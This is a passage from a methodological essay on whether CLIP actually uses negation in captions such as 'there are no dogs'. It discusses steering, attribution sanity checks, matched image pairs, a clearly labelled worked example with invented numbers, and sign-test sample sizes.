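where α sets the strength. For example, if h = (3, 4), w = (0, 1) and α = 0.2, the new activation is (2.4, 3.2) + (0, 1) = (2.4, 4.2). They apply this at every layer when a query contains a negation. Unlike a fixed addition to the final vector, a change inside the encoder can interact with the noun in later layers, so it could in principle have a different effect for "no dogs" and "no cars".

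They tested steering on SimpleNeg, their set of short queries. The table shows how often judges of each size found that the top photograph fitted the scene and lacked the object the query excluded.

| Model | Largest judge | Middle judge | Smallest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

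Steering clearly improves on plain CLIP. It does about as well as fine-tuning on 12 million examples, and which of the two ranks higher depends on the judge. The improvement is good evidence that CLIP can give better results for negated queries without changes to its weights.

It is less clear that CLIP improves because it uses the negation. The combined score also rises if the photographs fit the scene better, as it did for NegCLIP on NegBench. The factor (1 − α) also weakens everything in the end marker's activation, including the denied noun, and weakening that noun would by itself help a little. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the gain depends on the direction. COCO-Confusion would be a good test of whether steering makes CLIP reject the denied object, since every candidate already contains the affirmed one.

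PeakPatch, from Lu, Chen and Chaterji's *What CLIP Knows but Cannot Say* (2026), trains a small network to correct CLIP's score using its intermediate activations. Pokhrel and colleagues list its accuracy on VALSE's existence test as 80.4%, compared with 69.3% for plain CLIP in their own run. The intermediate activations therefore contain useful information that the final score leaves out, though the added network may be partly responsible for interpreting it.

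Alshehri and colleagues tried a simpler intervention on the final text vector. They split the vector for "no X" into a part along the vector for "a X" and a remainder, then multiplied the remainder by λ. For vectors of length one, the new score is

c · s(I, "a X") + λ [s(I, "no X") − c · s(I, "a X")]

where c is the cosine between the two text vectors. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary score for "no X". A larger λ amplifies whatever "no" contributes beyond the noun.

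In the example of the two parks, suppose c is 0.9 and "some dogs" takes the place of "a X". The noun part is 0.252 for the park with dogs and 0.18 for the park without them, which puts the wrong picture ahead by 0.072. The remainder is −0.002 for the park with dogs and 0 for the other, which puts the right picture ahead by 0.002. The ranking becomes correct only when λ exceeds 36.

On real images, amplification raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 12% to about 66%. It failed for queries of the form "neither A nor B" because the remainder usually ranks the wrong image higher for these queries, ordering only 17% of pairs correctly.

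The 66% is also modest for a method that requires knowing which object the caption denies. Alshehri and colleagues also used that knowledge to score the images for "a X" and reverse the ranking. This ordered 88.7% of pairs correctly without using CLIP's representation of "no".

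## A procedure for running the test and judging its result

Changing a word or an image gives a firmer answer than attribution does. A good test therefore starts with those changes and uses attribution to help explain the result:

1. Decide what "uses negation" should mean. It could mean that "no" changes the score, that the model ranks images correctly, or that it applies "no" to the right object. Each claim needs different data. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend fixing the task first, and they cite a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that this inference can fail, as can the inference from a low value on "no". The steps below test whether the model ranks images correctly.

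2. Build minimal pairs of captions and matched pairs of images. The captions need the same number of tokens, as in "there are some dogs" and "there are no dogs". Some captions won't fit such a pattern, and Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt left out 15 of them in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*. The images should show similar scenes with and without the object, which should be large and easy to recognise. For their X-ray captions, Abbasi and colleagues used only cases whose annotations gave the presence or absence of the disease with high certainty.

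3. Measure the negation margin before computing any attribution, because it directly answers whether the model ranks the images correctly. Score both images under the affirmative caption too. If the model fails to prefer the dog picture for "there are some dogs", it may not recognise the dogs, and a model that ignores "no" would then get a positive margin by accident. Report those pairs separately.

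4. Compute the attribution of "no" at the token embeddings with at least two methods, and keep the signs. Late-layer methods can miss information that has already moved to other positions. A reasonable choice is gradient times input plus the exact change in score when "no" replaces "some", which equals integrated gradients with "some" as the baseline. If they disagree about that replacement, believe the exact change.

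5. Repeat the computation for control words in the same place, such as "some" and "the", with the same images. Short abstract words tend to get low values anyway. When "some" is the baseline, it can't also be the control, so compare the effect of replacing "some" with "no" to that of replacing it with "the".

6. Average the attributions separately for images with and without the object, since the correct effects have opposite signs and could cancel in a single average.

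7. Use many objects, wordings and image pairs, and report how much the results vary. A single prompt can't show whether a difference of 0.01 is unusual.

### A copy that certainly ignores "no"

Replacing the embedding of "no" with that of "some" just before the text encoder shows what attribution looks like when a model ignores negation. "There are no dogs" then has the same text vector as "there are some dogs". This takes no training, and it also tests the code, since the two captions must get identical scores for every image.

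The attribution at that position will usually not be zero, because "some" can contribute to the score too. If its share is 0.11, then 0.11 is the share to expect for this caption and method when the model ignores the negation completely. The 0.107 that Vu and Sheshappanavar called low needs to be compared with a reference value like this. The gradient has to be taken at the substituted embedding, because the gradient at the discarded embedding of "no" is zero by construction and can't serve as a reference.

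A small addition to the score makes a copy with a uniform shift. Let e be the embedding in the word's place and add

c · (e − e_some) · (e_no − e_some) / ‖e_no − e_some‖²

This adds c when the word is "no" and nothing when it is "some", whatever the image. With c = 0.025, integrated gradients with "some" as the baseline attributes an extra 0.025 to "no", while all the margins stay the same. If a proposed attribution test scores this copy higher on negation than the original model, the test is measuring the wrong thing.

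### The randomisation check

An attribution can also look plausible without depending on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared attribution maps for images with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model at all. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. They proposed two checks:

- In the parameter check, one replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the attributions again. Adebayo and colleagues did this cumulatively from the output layer down to the input, and also for one layer at a time. If the attributions hardly change, they do not depend on the trained weights.
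- In the data check, one trains a second model on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them (over 95% training accuracy), then compares its attributions with those of the normal model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports results of the parameter check on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same after the model's weights were randomized. This is a good reason to run the check on any method that removes negative values, including those made for CLIP.

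For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the maps from trained and randomised networks remained similar when the signs of the attributions were ignored. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) explained why the unsigned maps looked so similar in *A Note About*, a response to an earlier version of the work. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns those pixels zero attribution in any network, which raises the correlation. Even without the black pixels, the unsigned correlation levelled off near 0.4. Random gradients gave 0.42, because the method multiplies both sets of gradients by the same image.

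Captions can produce the same artefact. If the baseline is "there are some dogs", every word except "no" gets an attribution of zero in any encoder, so a correlation across the words would be meaningless. Correlating the attributions for "no" across many images and captions is better.

The outcome also depends on the task. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both maps could be reasonable. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, so it passed the check. They conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

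Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. First, pure noise scores extremely well on the check, because two random maps have nothing in common. Second, randomising from the top leaves much of the network in place. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals because skip connections carried information around that layer. A faithful attribution should then stay similar too. They recommend using the check only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

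Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two refinements. Smooth MPRT averages the attributions over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises from the bottom up. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole model and measures how much the entropy of the attribution values rises:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

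The entropy comes from a histogram of the values, and a positive result means the attributions became less structured. I expect this to work poorly on a single caption, because four or five words are too few for a useful histogram.

 

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) report the most relevant results for captions in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then randomised its layers, with ten trials per layer. The median similarity between the integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero, so the method passed the sanity check. They explain this low similarity by the fact that a word's value is a sum over all the dimensions of its embedding, where positive and negative entries cancel. In images, by contrast, multiplying by the input leaves a visible copy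 of the picture.

For CLIP, a sensible version keeps the image encoder and the token embeddings, randomises every layer of the text encoder, and repeats this with at least ten random seeds, since one random encoder can resemble the trained one by luck. The signed values of "no" should on average be uncorrelated with the originals. The control words also need checking, because if "no" has a longer embedding than "some", gradient times input may give "no" larger values even in a random encoder. That part of the gap does not come from learning. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise computing attributions with and without the multiplication by the input, which would help to reveal the effect of embedding length.

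Passing shows only that the attribution values depend on the trained weights. A model that has learned to shift every score when the input contains "no" would pass.

### Combining the margin and the attribution

In the table below, "above the controls" means that "no" has a clearly larger effect than the control words, in either direction, on at least one of the two groups of images. A margin is "near zero" if its average is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

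| Margin | "No" above the controls | "No" no different from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The model ranks the images correctly, and "no" probably helps. Test captions such as "a cat but no dog". | The attribution may have missed the effect, or the model may prefer these images anyway. Check the ranking under "some". |
| Near zero | "No" may cancel the noun or erase the caption's content. Compare the results for "no dogs" and "no cars". | The model may not recognise the object. Check the affirmative caption and use clearer images. |
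| Negative | "No" has an effect, but it is uniform, too weak or in the wrong direction. Compare the two groups of images. | The model probably ignores "no". Confirm this by swapping in "some". |

The margin takes priority over the attribution in every row. If the margin is positive and the ranking reverses when "some" replaces "no", then "no" is responsible for the correct ranking, even if its attribution is low.

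A near-zero margin with a control-level attribution usually means that the model does not distinguish the two images even for the affirmative caption, "there are some dogs", so it is not a partial success. If "no" makes no difference, the margin can be zero only when the affirmative caption also favors neither image.

Ordinary CLIP probably belongs in the cell with a negative margin and an effect above the controls. Alshehri and colleagues found that changing "X" to "not X" shifts the text vector in a fairly consistent direction across objects, with a cosine of 0.62. If the cosine were 1, "not" would move every caption in the same direction and could not single out the denied object. A cosine of 0.62 allows for an object-specific part but doesn't show that this part is correct.

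### An example with invented numbers

Suppose we test a model on 100 independent pairs of matched photographs, where one photograph in each pair shows dogs and the other doesn't. All the numbers here are invented, and the table gives averages.

| Quantity | With dogs | Without dogs | Without minus with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "there are some dogs" | 0.280 | 0.210 | −0.070 |
| Score of "there are no dogs" | 0.262 | 0.216 | −0.046 |
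| Effect of "no" relative to "some" | −0.018 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Effect of "the" relative to "some" | −0.003 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Gradient times input for "no" | −0.011 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Gradient times input for "some" | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Gradient times input for "the" | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

The average margin is −0.046, so the model usually ranks the dog picture first. Yet "no" lowers the scores of dog pictures and raises those of the others, and both methods give this result. The control word "the" lowers both groups by nearly the same amount, with a difference of only −0.002 − (−0.003) = 0.001. The result therefore belongs in the cell with a negative margin and an effect above the controls. The effect has the right direction but is too weak. It removes about a third of the 0.070 lead and would have to be about three times as large to reverse the average ranking.

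Averaging over all 200 photographs would have hidden most of this, because the effect of "no" would have been −0.006, much closer to the −0.0025 for "the".

Now suppose the margin is positive in 22 of the 100 pairs, while the copy that ignores "no" gets 9 right. If 14 pairs changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, the word clearly helps. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven among 15 changed pairs would have a probability of about 0.001. But the model is still wrong in 78 pairs. A sensible next step is to check whether "no dogs" also changes the ranking of pictures with and without cats. If it doesn't, the effect is specific to the denied object, and strengthening it through training or steering is worth trying.

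### How many image pairs are enough

A sign test shows whether a model ranks more pairs correctly than guessing would. It counts the positive margins and asks how likely a count at least that far from half would be if positive and negative margins were equally common. For 100 independent pairs:

| Correct pairs | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.057 |
| 61 | 0.035 |
| 65 | 0.0035 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant if the model gets at least 61 of 100 pairs right. A model whose long-run accuracy is 60% would reach 61 slightly less than half the time, so detecting such a modest ability reliably takes more than 100 pairs.

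The pairs have to be independent. Ten wordings tested on the same two photographs count as one pair, so the test should use the average of their margins. Reusing a photograph in several pairs also makes the p-value too small. If the pairs cover several objects, results for the same object may be similar, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling objects, each with all its pairs, instead of single pairs.

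A model that recognises objects well but ignores "no" gets far fewer than half the pairs right, like the copy that got 9 out of 100. A score of 50, which is what guessing would give on average, could therefore be a large improvement on ignoring "no", even though it is useless for search.

### Signs of a failed test and what to report

Some results mean that the test itself needs fixing before anyone draws a conclusion about the model:

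- The copy with the substituted embedding gives "there are no dogs" a different score from "there are some dogs".
- Integrated gradients misses the score difference it should add up to by an amount comparable to the value of "no".
- The affirmative caption often fails to rank the image with the object first.
- "No" exceeds the control words by as much in randomised encoders as in the trained one.
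- The conclusion reverses after a small change in the baseline, the layers or the treatment of special tokens.
- A few prompts or images account for most of the average effect.

A paper that uses attribution as evidence about negation should report at least:

- the exact model, the captions and how the authors matched the images
- the negation margins and the share of pairs with a positive margin, along with the results for the affirmative captions
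- the attribution formula, baseline, layers, counted tokens and any normalisation
- signed values for "no" and the control words, separately for images with and without the object
- the number of independent image pairs, the spread across them and, for fine-tuned models, the spread across training runs
- the results of both calibrations
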